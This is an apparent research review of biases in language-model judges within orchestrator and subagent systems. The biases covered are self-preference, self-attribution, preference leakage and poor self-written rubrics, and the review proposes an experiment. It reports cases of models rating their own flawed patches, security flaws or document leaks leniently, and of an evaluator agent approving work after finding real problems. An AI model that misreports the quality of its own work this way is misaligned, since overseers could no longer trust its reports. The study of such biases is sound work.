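| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.20 | 0.71 / 0.72 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is less alarming than it looks because 97% of its verdicts there were correct. A judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have the same ratio. GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than other models' and easier to miss. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how hard the judges collectively found them to assess, then made comparisons within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was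 0 in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so subtle errors may explain much of its apparent bias.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual scoring would predict, which could decide a close ranking. Self-preference there was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. On IFEval, judges showed much less bias when they scored with rubrics than when they chose between two answers.

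Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that language-model judges did not favor their own output. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times.

| Graded by | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
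|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Sonnet | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Scores are fractions of full marks. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers scores 0.013 higher than Sonnet's judges did, and gave Sonnet's answers scores 0.022 higher. The difference is −0.009, a negligible tilt away from their own model.

### Does an answer key make the difference?

Lin's judges had an official answer to compare with for 16 of the 24 questions. Pombal and colleagues' judges on IFEval and HealthBench saw a criterion but no reference answer. Without an independent answer to check against, a judge often has to solve the problem again, and it may repeat the mistake it made as a writer.

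Lin tested how much the key mattered by regrading 12 of the questions with less guidance. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the score depends only on the answer and 0 when it depends only on the grader. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping any official answer barely changed the correlation, from 0.880 to 0.888. Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks.

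The answer key made the grading more reliable, but Lin didn't report whether judges favored their own output without it. Lin published the 576 verdicts given without any guidance, so this should be fairly easy to check. Until someone breaks them down by judge and writer, the answer key is only a plausible explanation for the two studies' different results.

Judges may favor their own output less when they can compare an answer against something instead of solving the task again. Pombal and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. Self-preference ratios were mostly close to 1 on IFEval, where a judge can check an instruction such as "no commas" by looking at the text. They were highest on code, where a judge has to work out what a program would do. On HealthBench, some criteria state the fact that a good answer should contain, much like an answer key, and self-preference was lower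 for accuracy than for communication.

However, Lin's experiment might have been too small to detect the bias. The answers earned about 87% of full marks, so a judge could wrongly award at most the remaining 13%. If the judges awarded back 15% of the marks their own model lost and 10% of those the other model lost, a ratio of 1.5, the average score would shift by less than 0.01. An effect that small could easily go undetected with 24 questions. Pombal and colleagues would see the same bias clearly because they count only failures.

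Rubrics without an answer key don't seem to protect much against self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how each judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked it. Every judge in the main comparison ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect.

### Disguising the author

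If judges favour work because they recognise it, hiding the author should help, but that takes more than leaving off the name. Most of the judges described so far weren't told who had written what, and in the medical study, telling them reduced self-preference by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by changing the text of answers to hide who wrote them. Five models read long passages, answered multiple-choice questions and explained their answers. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognising it as its own and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63.

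Another model then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Lower answer quality can't explain much of the effect, because people rated the altered versions as equally good and the same changes had much less influence on judges that hadn't written the answer. Changing the style of code but not its function had a similar effect.

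Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected this fuller disguise to work better, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. Once the styles matched, the answers still differed in what they claimed, and the judge chose the one that matched its beliefs. They conclude that no disguise can remove this preference entirely, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct.

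A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes the same mechanism. A judge marks an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the results. Two copies of one model are more likely to agree than two different models, so they approve each other's answers more often. A human examiner marking their own earlier answers would also approve them more often than someone else's.

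Style still has some influence of its own. When Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's reasoning to the rival's correct choice, the three stronger models became more willing to accept that choice. Weaker models instead became more likely to pick their original wrong answer when it came with the rival's reasoning.

One weakness of the paraphrasing experiment is that a judge that disagrees with an answer might paraphrase it badly, for instance by dropping the detail that made it convincing. Chen, Wang and colleagues avoided this by having DeepSeek-V3, which was neither judge nor writer, rewrite both answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Having an outside model rewrite the answers therefore seems worth trying, though some bias remained here too.

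Familiarity explains less than Wataoka and colleagues proposed. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs with similarly low perplexity for the judge, and on code the self-preference ratio was still 1.48. Recognition predicted self-preference better, with a ratio of 1.88 for outputs that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for the rest. But a judge might identify an answer as its own because it agrees with the answer, in which case recognition would not be the cause of the preference.

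### When the orchestrator judges its own model's work

These findings don't apply exactly even when the orchestrator and its subagents run on the same model, because each subagent writes with a different prompt and perhaps with search results the orchestrator never sees.

Self-preference also depends on the form of the judgment. Many of the larger biases come from judges that choose between their own answer and a rival's, while an orchestrator often receives one piece of work and decides whether to accept it. If every subagent is a copy of the orchestrator, self-preference would make the orchestrator lenient towards all of them rather than partial to one.

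In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the judge missed 20% of the 18 execution errors, or 3.6. If its own model had done the work and the ratio were 1.5, it would have missed 30%, or 5.4. Those extra 1.8 errors are a real loss, but the same judge missed 9.5 instruction errors when it had only the instructions to check against. Unless the ratio is very high, what the orchestrator checks against probably matters more than whether it favours its own model.

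Where subagents run on different models, the orchestrator might give more work to models from its own family or choose their drafts more often. Evidence on family preference is mixed. Anthropic's tutorial pairs Opus with Haiku, and the closest match in Pombal and colleagues' study is Sonnet judging Haiku, with family ratios of 1.62 on code, 1.10 on simple instructions and 0.89 on medical conversations. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for leading models to judge their own families more leniently. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small family preferences, and Qwen 72B was 2.78 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

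Choosing subagents from another developer may not remove the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour other models that behave like them. To check a particular orchestrator for this bias, a developer could repeat Roytburg and colleagues' test on the developer's own tasks. The orchestrator would receive equally flawed work from its own model and from others, without names, and the developer would compare how often it accepts each.

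Disguising a subagent's answer would help little against mistakes that the orchestrator shares. If GPT-5 and its subagent both believe that *The Calamity Club* came out in 1913, changing two words of the subagent's answer won't make the orchestrator doubt the date. An answer key from an independent source could expose the error, but a key written by the orchestrator would repeat it. Lin's official answers came from examination boards.

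## Do judges favor work that follows their own instructions?

When an orchestrator delegates tasks to another developer's model, self-preference bias should mostly disappear, but the orchestrator is still judging work done to its own instructions. If the user meant a novel but the instructions specified a song, the orchestrator might accept the song's release year because it matches the instructions.

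A judge favors its own instructions only if it accepts work that follows them more often than it would had someone else written the same instructions. Accepting the answer wouldn't prove this, because any judge that uses the instructions as its standard would accept it, whoever wrote them. None of the experiments below made that comparison. The closest evidence comes from models that rate their own earlier actions, judges that assess models trained on the judges' own writing, and judges that write their own rubrics.

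### Commitment within a conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code patches, emails and other actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's first message. In a second version, the same action appeared in an earlier turn of the model's, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

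All the models showed self-attribution bias in at least some settings. The clearest figures come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. GPT-5 wrote patches and rated their correctness. Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

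| Model rating GPT-5's patches | Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Its own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | The same turn as the rating | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own earlier turn, or the same turn | 0.99 |

In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs of correct and incorrect patches in the wrong order. In its own turn, it got 8 or 11 in 100 wrong, mainly because its ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones.

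The effect was sometimes large. In one setting, the bias made approval five times more likely for patches with security flaws that the model had introduced after reading a malicious comment in the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 0 out of 10 when the leak appeared as its own action, and 9 or 10 when it did not. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

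Telling the judge who wrote a patch had little effect. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the judge itself, another model or nobody as the author. Having the judge reason more before rating didn't consistently help.

The Claude Sonnet 4 result is the most useful one in the table for an orchestrator. Claude separated good patches from bad ones just as well when GPT-5's patch was placed in Claude's own turn. In this test, the bias appeared only when the judge had actually written the patch. A subagent's work usually returns to the orchestrator as tool output, outside the orchestrator's turn, and in the Claude example a different model wrote it. So this experiment gives little reason to expect the orchestrator to be lenient toward the work itself.

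The orchestrator did write its instructions, however, and they sit in its own earlier turn, in the call that started the subagent. To judge the answer against the original request, it has to reconsider, at least implicitly, its instruction to "find the year of the song". This puts it in much the same position as GPT-5 when it overrated its faulty patches. If the bias extends from patches to instructions, the orchestrator would be too slow to doubt its own reading of the request.

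That is an extrapolation, but one of Khullar and colleagues' smaller tests makes it more plausible. Models rated every option in a multiple-choice question, picked one, and then rated all the options again. They tended to rate their pick higher the second time. They hadn't written the options, so a preference for their own writing can't explain the change. An orchestrator makes a similar choice when it picks one reading of an ambiguous title. Some of the increase might be reasonable, though, if picking an answer made the model think harder about the question.

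Models also didn't always need to have written something themselves to favor it. In prepared scenarios involving phishing emails and fake security warnings, they rated risky actions more leniently when these appeared in their own turn, even though they had produced none of them. Khullar and colleagues tested only short conversations, not long agent runs, where dozens of messages may separate an instruction from the work it produced.

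### Judges and the models they helped train

An orchestrator may also judge a subagent that was trained on its answers, since developers often train small, cheap models on answers from larger ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges often favor models trained on their answers. They call this preference leakage because the judge's preferences reach the other model through the training data.

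GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the trained copies' answers on two sets of open-ended questions.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For a pair of models i and j, the first step is to calculate how far model i's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' ratings:

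excess(i) = [W(i, i) − average of W(i, i) and W(i, j)] / average of W(i, i) and W(i, j)

The preference leakage score is the average of excess(i) and excess(j). Suppose each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge's student 38%. Each student averages 50% across the two judges, so each excess is 12/50, and the score is 24%. Li and colleagues found a similar score, 23.6%, for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students.

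They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
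| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model, but it was much weaker between separately built models in the same family. The developer's name is therefore a poor predictor of this risk. If another company trained a subagent on the judge's answers, that subagent could share more of the judge's style than an older model from the judge's own family.

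The size of the effect also depended heavily on the pair of judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama they were only −0.1% and 1.7%. Every large score involves Gemini. Because each score averages two judges, we can't tell from it whether Gemini favored its own students unusually strongly or the other judges marked them down.

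The judges seem to have responded to style. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. But a small text classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the training had left clear stylistic traces. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove those traces cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

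Most subagents only receive instructions from their orchestrator and never train on its answers. Li and colleagues tested a closer case by putting four of a judge's answers into the student's prompt as examples. The leakage score was −2.7%, so the judges showed no favoritism. This is mildly reassuring, but examples mostly convey a writing style, while instructions also determine what the answer is about. A preference for a certain style can't explain why an orchestrator would accept the year of a song in place of the year of a novel.

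Another variant is relevant to whether training subagents on an orchestrator's scores would make the orchestrator favor them. Each large model judged pairs of answers, and the student then learned, through direct preference optimisation, to produce the kind of answer that model preferred. The resulting score was 5.2%, much lower than for students that imitated the judge's own answers. Longer training on the judge's verdicts might have raised the score.

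### Rubrics the judge wrote itself

An orchestrator often has to decide what counts as good work before it can judge any. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this, using 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The pairs were chosen to include hard cases, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. People wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric.

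| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the pairs misled them. Writing a rubric improved every judge's accuracy, but the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points across the seven models tested. Having a model write more criteria didn't close this gap. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

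Five methods of generating rubrics with models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubrics.

One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge accepted an answer that assumed 3% and rejected the one that asked for the rate. The imagined rubric for the water bottle had the same flaw.

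The problem persists in newer models. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% on the same benchmark with no rubric and 60.3% with a rubric it wrote itself. Sun and colleagues attribute this to criteria that are too general. A model asked to write a rubric lists qualities such as clarity and completeness, which both candidates may satisfy, whereas people name the detail that separates a good answer from a tempting bad one.

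To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues had a model study more than 36,000 earlier preference judgments and write criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the other. A small selector then picked six criteria for each new request. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy rose from 59.0% with its own rubrics to 82.8% with the selected criteria, close to the 83.1% it reached with human rubrics. The judge could evidently already apply good criteria. The comparison may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the earlier judgments came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied material for the benchmark. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the criteria and the benchmark may still reflect the same annotators' tastes.

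These results show that judges write poor rubrics, not that they favor their own. To show favoritism, Zhang and colleagues would have needed judges to swap rubrics with equally capable models. The closest comparison in Sun and colleagues' results is some evidence against favoritism. GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% with rubrics from a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to write them, which is worse than with its own. A larger outside model might have written better rubrics.

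The benchmark may understate the difficulty for an orchestrator. The benchmark's judges wrote rubrics directly from the user's request, while an orchestrator may write them from instructions that already misstate that request.

### Judges that barely respond to a change of rubric

A faulty rubric can do harm only if the judge follows it, and some judges hardly seem to. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion while keeping the medical conversation and the answer the same. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

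However, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. It also changed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and reversed the answer. This looks more like weak judging than strong preferences. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and answers, so some of the reversals may have been faulty despite a manual check.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, in *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of university-level mathematical proofs. The model graded proofs with two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed any sound argument that an expert would accept, while the stricter one also penalised students who used advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation with human experts' grades was 0.69 with the expert rubric and 0.67 with the stricter one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude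 that the model's own idea of a correct proof largely overrode the extra instructions.

Some of that stability is expected, because the rubrics agree on any proof that is plainly wrong or uses only course material. A correlation can also stay the same when every grade falls by a similar amount. Still, the stricter rubric lowered the judges' average grade for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs only from 0.957 to 0.926. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the first drafts of both rubrics, which human experts then revised, so it was partly applying its own criteria when grading. The study included no rubrics drafted by another model for comparison.

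These findings seem to conflict with *RubricBench*, where capable judges changed many verdicts after receiving a better rubric. One possible explanation is that a rubric helps most when it covers something the judge would have overlooked, such as the missing interest rate. It may help least when it contradicts the judge's own assessment, for example by requiring a lower score for a proof that the judge considers correct but that uses the wrong theorem.

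If that explanation is right, ignoring the written rubric won't necessarily protect an orchestrator from its own mistakes. It could accept work from a subagent that departs from the instructions for a good reason. But it could also keep its original interpretation of the request when someone gives it a better rubric, because its own opinion would still determine how it reads both.

### Supervisors and the employees they hired

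People who make a decision often judge its results too kindly, a tendency psychologists call escalation bias. Schoorman (1988) studied it in a large public-sector organisation where supervisors had taken part in hiring some of the employees they rated. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) reports that, compared with employees they had no part in hiring, these supervisors gave higher ratings to those they had helped to hire and wanted, and lower ratings to those hired over their objections, though the second effect was weaker.

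Schoorman had no independent measure of how well the employees worked. Supervisors may have been good at choosing them, in which case some of the higher ratings were deserved. The same problem complicates studies of self-preference.

Angelovski and colleagues studied this in a laboratory experiment. Each session had 16 participants, five of them managers. After the candidates filled in a personality questionnaire, each manager recommended one of them. The manager then supervised three employees: the recommended candidate, a candidate the manager had passed over, and one assigned from the start. The employees answered two questions about a business case. Three outside experts also graded the answers, as a standard for measuring the managers' bias.

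Managers showed escalation bias in all four versions of the experiment, overrating the employee they had chosen or underrating the one they had passed over. Paying managers according to results or having them do the task first made them stricter with both employees but didn't remove the bias, which shifted from overrating the chosen employee to underrating the other.

In three of the four versions, fellow employees who had made no hiring decision showed a similar bias once they knew whom the manager had chosen. Someone else's commitment can evidently bias an evaluator, so the same may happen to any judge that receives the orchestrator's opinion before the work.

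Other laboratory studies also found that people favor those they had supported, but offer less support for the finding that people underrate those they had opposed. In *Bias in performance ratings*, a replication with 210 participants, people overrated the candidate they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected. Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance*, found that managers gave higher ratings to employees whose promotion they had supported than to those they had advised against promoting.

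Hiring someone is more like choosing which subagent gets a task than writing its instructions. A supervisor may also want to look competent, a motive that an orchestrator may not have. The human studies are therefore a reason to run the experiment on models, but only weak evidence of how it would turn out.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Two models from different developers, A and B, could each write instructions for the same few hundred requests. A third model would do the work, which removes self-preference from the comparison. A and B would then both judge every piece of work, seeing the original request, the instructions and the result. Before the judging, the experimenters would determine whether each result satisfied the original request, using sources or mechanical checks independent of both judges.

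Some instructions would need faults, such as asking for a film when the user wants a novel. The important cases are those where the third model follows a faulty instruction well, so that a judge should reject the result. The following acceptance rates for such work are invented:

| Judge | A wrote the instructions | B wrote the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 36% | 40% |

Let p(j, i) be the share of this bad work that judge j accepts when model i wrote the instructions. The effect of judging work done to one's own instructions is

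effect = ½ × {[p(A, A) − p(A, B)] + [p(B, B) − p(B, A)]}

Here it is ½ × (20 + 4) = 12 percentage points. Judge A's results alone would suggest 20 points, but some of A's faults may be harder for anyone to notice. The formula cancels out differences in how noticeable the faults are and in how lenient the two judges are overall.

If the experimenters insert the faults, A hasn't really written its faulty instructions, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the bias may then shrink or vanish. The experiment should therefore include faults that the models make themselves. Recent books with ambiguous titles would probably produce many such faults, as they did when GPT-5 delegated web searches.

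With natural faults, a model may also miss a fault out of ignorance. If it has never heard of a novel, it may overlook it both when writing the instructions and when judging the work. To separate this ignorance from commitment to its own instructions, the experimenters would have a second copy of A judge the same material in a fresh conversation, with A's instructions in the user's message. Both copies have the same gaps in knowledge, but only the original has the instructions in its own earlier turn. If the original accepts 50% of the bad work and the fresh copy accepts 45%, having written the instructions in that conversation accounts for only 5 points. Planted faults also reduce the problem of ignorance, since the experimenters can choose facts that both models know.

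The experimenters should also include good work that departs from a faulty instruction. A judge that favors work that follows its instructions would reject too much of this good work, and an experiment that counted only the bad work the judge accepted would miss this. Careless work done under sound instructions would show whether the judge is lenient about everything.

This would take few resources. With acceptance rates near 40% and 250 independent pieces of bad work for each combination of judge and writer, the standard error of the effect would be about 3 points, which is small enough to easily detect a 12-point effect but not a 3-point one.

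## What does separating the roles improve, and at what cost?

Many designers already use a judge separate from the orchestrator, which can be anything from a second copy of the same model to a proof checker. The benefit depends mostly on what information the judge has and what it can check. The studies below mostly compare a separate judge with an agent that judges its own work. None compares a separate judge with an orchestrator in the combined role under otherwise equal conditions, so they offer only indirect evidence about that role.

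### Degrees of separation

| What is different about the judge | What this can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, same model | Attachment to choices made earlier in the conversation | Gaps in knowledge, a taste for its own style, and any misreading in the text it receives |
| Different prompt | Some leniency, and the habit of judging by the instructions alone | Errors the model can't recognise |
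| Different model, same family | Some self-preference | Habits and mistakes that come from shared training |
| Different family | Most self-preference | Mistakes that many models make, and misreadings in the instructions |
| Separate evidence | Dependence on the orchestrator's or subagent's account | Poor judgment of that evidence, and anything it doesn't record |
| Mechanical check | Bias and leniency in applying the standard | Everything the check doesn't cover, and mistakes in the check itself |
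| Human | Misreadings of the request, if this is the person who made it | Lapses of attention, and delay |

A judge can combine several of these, and a lower row isn't always better than a higher one. In the invented example with 100 tasks, giving the judge the original request helped, but using a second model with the same instructions did not.

A fresh context is the easiest step, and it made GPT-5 a better judge of its own patches. According to *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, this helps because a reviewer that didn't choose the design can criticise it without contradicting its own work. The slides recommend showing the reviewer the code changes without the builder's explanation. They also warn that a second agent has almost no chance of finding anything new if it gets the same explanation and does the same job. This is teaching advice rather than a measured result,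 but it fits the orchestrator's case well. If GPT-5 tells a fresh copy of itself to check the release year of "the film *The Calamity Club*", the copy starts with the original mistake.

Switching to a sibling model may not help much, since GPT-5 overlooked its siblings' failures on code far more often than those of unrelated models. Some developers therefore use several model families at once. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (2026), one researcher's account, describes having Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each review every code change separately. If the three models' errors are correlated, the extra reviews will catch fewer mistakes than their number suggests.

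Only the person who made the request can say for certain whether they meant the novel or the film. Anyone who reviews the work for them also has to interpret the request, and people may disagree about quality, as the two readers of the laptop reports did.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic's Rajasekaran described a system that builds web applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a product specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and grades it. The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the evaluator and generator used the same model but had different contexts, prompts and evidence.

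Rajasekaran gave the judging to a separate evaluator because agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Separation alone didn't solve the problem. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and revised its prompt. After several rounds, the grading was reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

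Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, so separation helped partly by making the evaluator easier to adjust. An orchestrator might be harder to make sceptical because its prompt also has to cover planning and delegation, but Rajasekaran didn't test an orchestrator that judges its subagents.

The planner's specification was deliberately general, so the generator and evaluator agreed on a contract of acceptance criteria before any code existed. For each stage of the work, called a sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The contract for one sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator then tested the program against the contract and graded it on product depth, functionality,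 visual design and code quality. If any of the four scores fell below the threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

Agreeing on criteria in advance makes it harder for a judge to adjust its standard to whatever it receives. The evaluator's review of the proposed criteria matters because the worker helps set them and could make them too easy. Both agents still depended on the planner's reading of the request, so Rajasekaran kept technical detail out of the specification, fearing that a mistake there would spread to everything built on it.

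The planner's prompt encouraged it to be ambitious. The user asked for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviours and a playable test mode. The planner expanded this into a specification with 16 features, including music, an AI-assisted level designer and shareable links. The evaluator then held the generator to features the user had never mentioned. Most users would probably welcome these extras, but checking the work against the specification doesn't test whether the user wants them.

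### What the twentyfold cost paid for

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent for comparison. The game maker it built looked fine at first, but in the games themselves, characters appeared on screen and nothing responded to the controls. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game with some minor flaws, such as a wall too high to jump over.

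Much of that money paid for a bigger product. The system built 16 features over ten sprints, and every sprint included a negotiation, a round of building, a test in the browser and possibly repairs. The single agent attempted far less. The twentyfold figure therefore covers planning, building and judging together, and we can't tell from it how much the judge cost or how much it helped. A single agent with the same specification and budget might have found and fixed its broken controls. The evidence is also limited to an engineer's account of a few runs, and the main comparison uses one application from each system.

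Earlier trials on web page design suggest that part of the improvement came from the written criteria. Both the generator and the evaluator had the criteria in their prompts, and the first pages were noticeably better than pages made without them, even before the evaluator had given any feedback. Later rounds usually raised the scores further, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

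With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only after the generator had built it. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could already do reliably alone, but it remained useful on harder ones, such as a music production program that took about four hours and $124. There it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording sound. Most of the time went to building, so evaluation was probably a small part of the cost.

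UT Austin's slides give a rule for deciding when a second agent is worth its cost:

chance of an independent find × cost of a missed error > cost of the review

In the example with 100 tasks, a judge that sees the original request catches 5.5 more errors than one that sees only the instructions. If the judge with the request costs more to run, using it saves money only when a missed error costs more than about 18 times the extra cost of one review (100 / 5.5). If better models made half as many errors of each kind, that threshold would double to about 36. A second model that sees only the instructions and judges no better than the orchestrator catches no additional errors, so it isn't worth paying extra for.

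The rule doesn't account for the good work a judge may reject or the extra work each rejection triggers. That extra work may not improve the result, as with the revised laptop reports.

### A thousand agents and one proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. One lead agent split the problem into parts and assigned them to 999 helpers, who asked the lead when a task was unclear. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

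The lead instructed the helpers but didn't decide whether their proofs passed. Agents submitted proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader outside the hierarchy checked them. The researchers set the standard by supplying 60 statements to prove, the theorem itself and 59 milestones. If the lead divided the work badly, helpers would waste time, but a false proof still wouldn't pass. Martin and colleagues didn't run a second team whose lead graded the proofs for comparison, so the project shows that this separation can work on a very large scale, but not how much it improved the results.

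Formal proof is unusually well suited to automated evaluation. The theorem statement specifies the task exactly, any valid proof is acceptable, and a computer can check each step without information about who wrote it or why. People find this kind of checking hard. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, mathematicians reviewed it intensively for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap.

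Even a proof checker must be given the right statement to check. Lean would accept a valid proof of an easier theorem with the same name, much as GPT-5's subagent gave a correct year for the wrong work. An earlier team's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was the first complete computer-checked one when Anthropic published it in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Lean also lets an author put a placeholder where a proof should be, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the finished proof contained none.

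The check also doesn't measure qualities that a reader might care about, such as length. The earlier team's proof ran to 13 million lines and the 1,000 agents' proof was one-seventh as long, but Lean doesn't rank one above the other. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand, and something other than Lean would have to evaluate that explanation.

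Most office work has no equivalent of the theorem's statement. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a product description persuasive or a business report useful, and two good reports may disagree. A program can check some parts, such as whether the figures in a table add up or a quotation appears in its source, but the rest requires judgment.

### Hiding the tests from the workers

In program evolution, a language model writes many versions of a program, an evaluator scores them, and the best become starting points for new versions. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) divides this process into three decisions: govern (choose which earlier program to build on and what lessons to pass along), propose (write the next version) and judge (score it). Its system, EvoTrias, gives each decision to a different component. Scoring rules and other ordinary code do most of the governing,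 a coding agent proposes new versions, and a private evaluator returns only whether the program is valid, its score and some summary measures. The evaluator is a program, so the results concern mechanical checks, not language-model judges.

One experiment tested whether the agent that writes the programs should also direct the search. The model, evaluator and budget stayed the same, with three runs for each arrangement. On a signal-processing task, the separated version scored 0.760 and the self-directing agent scored 0.639. On a geometry problem where scores were already close to the best possible, the difference was tiny (2.634 against 2.625). The self-directing agent also cost more to run, using 19% to 28% more tokens because it kept rereading a growing history. However, the experiment separated instructing from doing, so it did not test the effect of separating instructing from judging.

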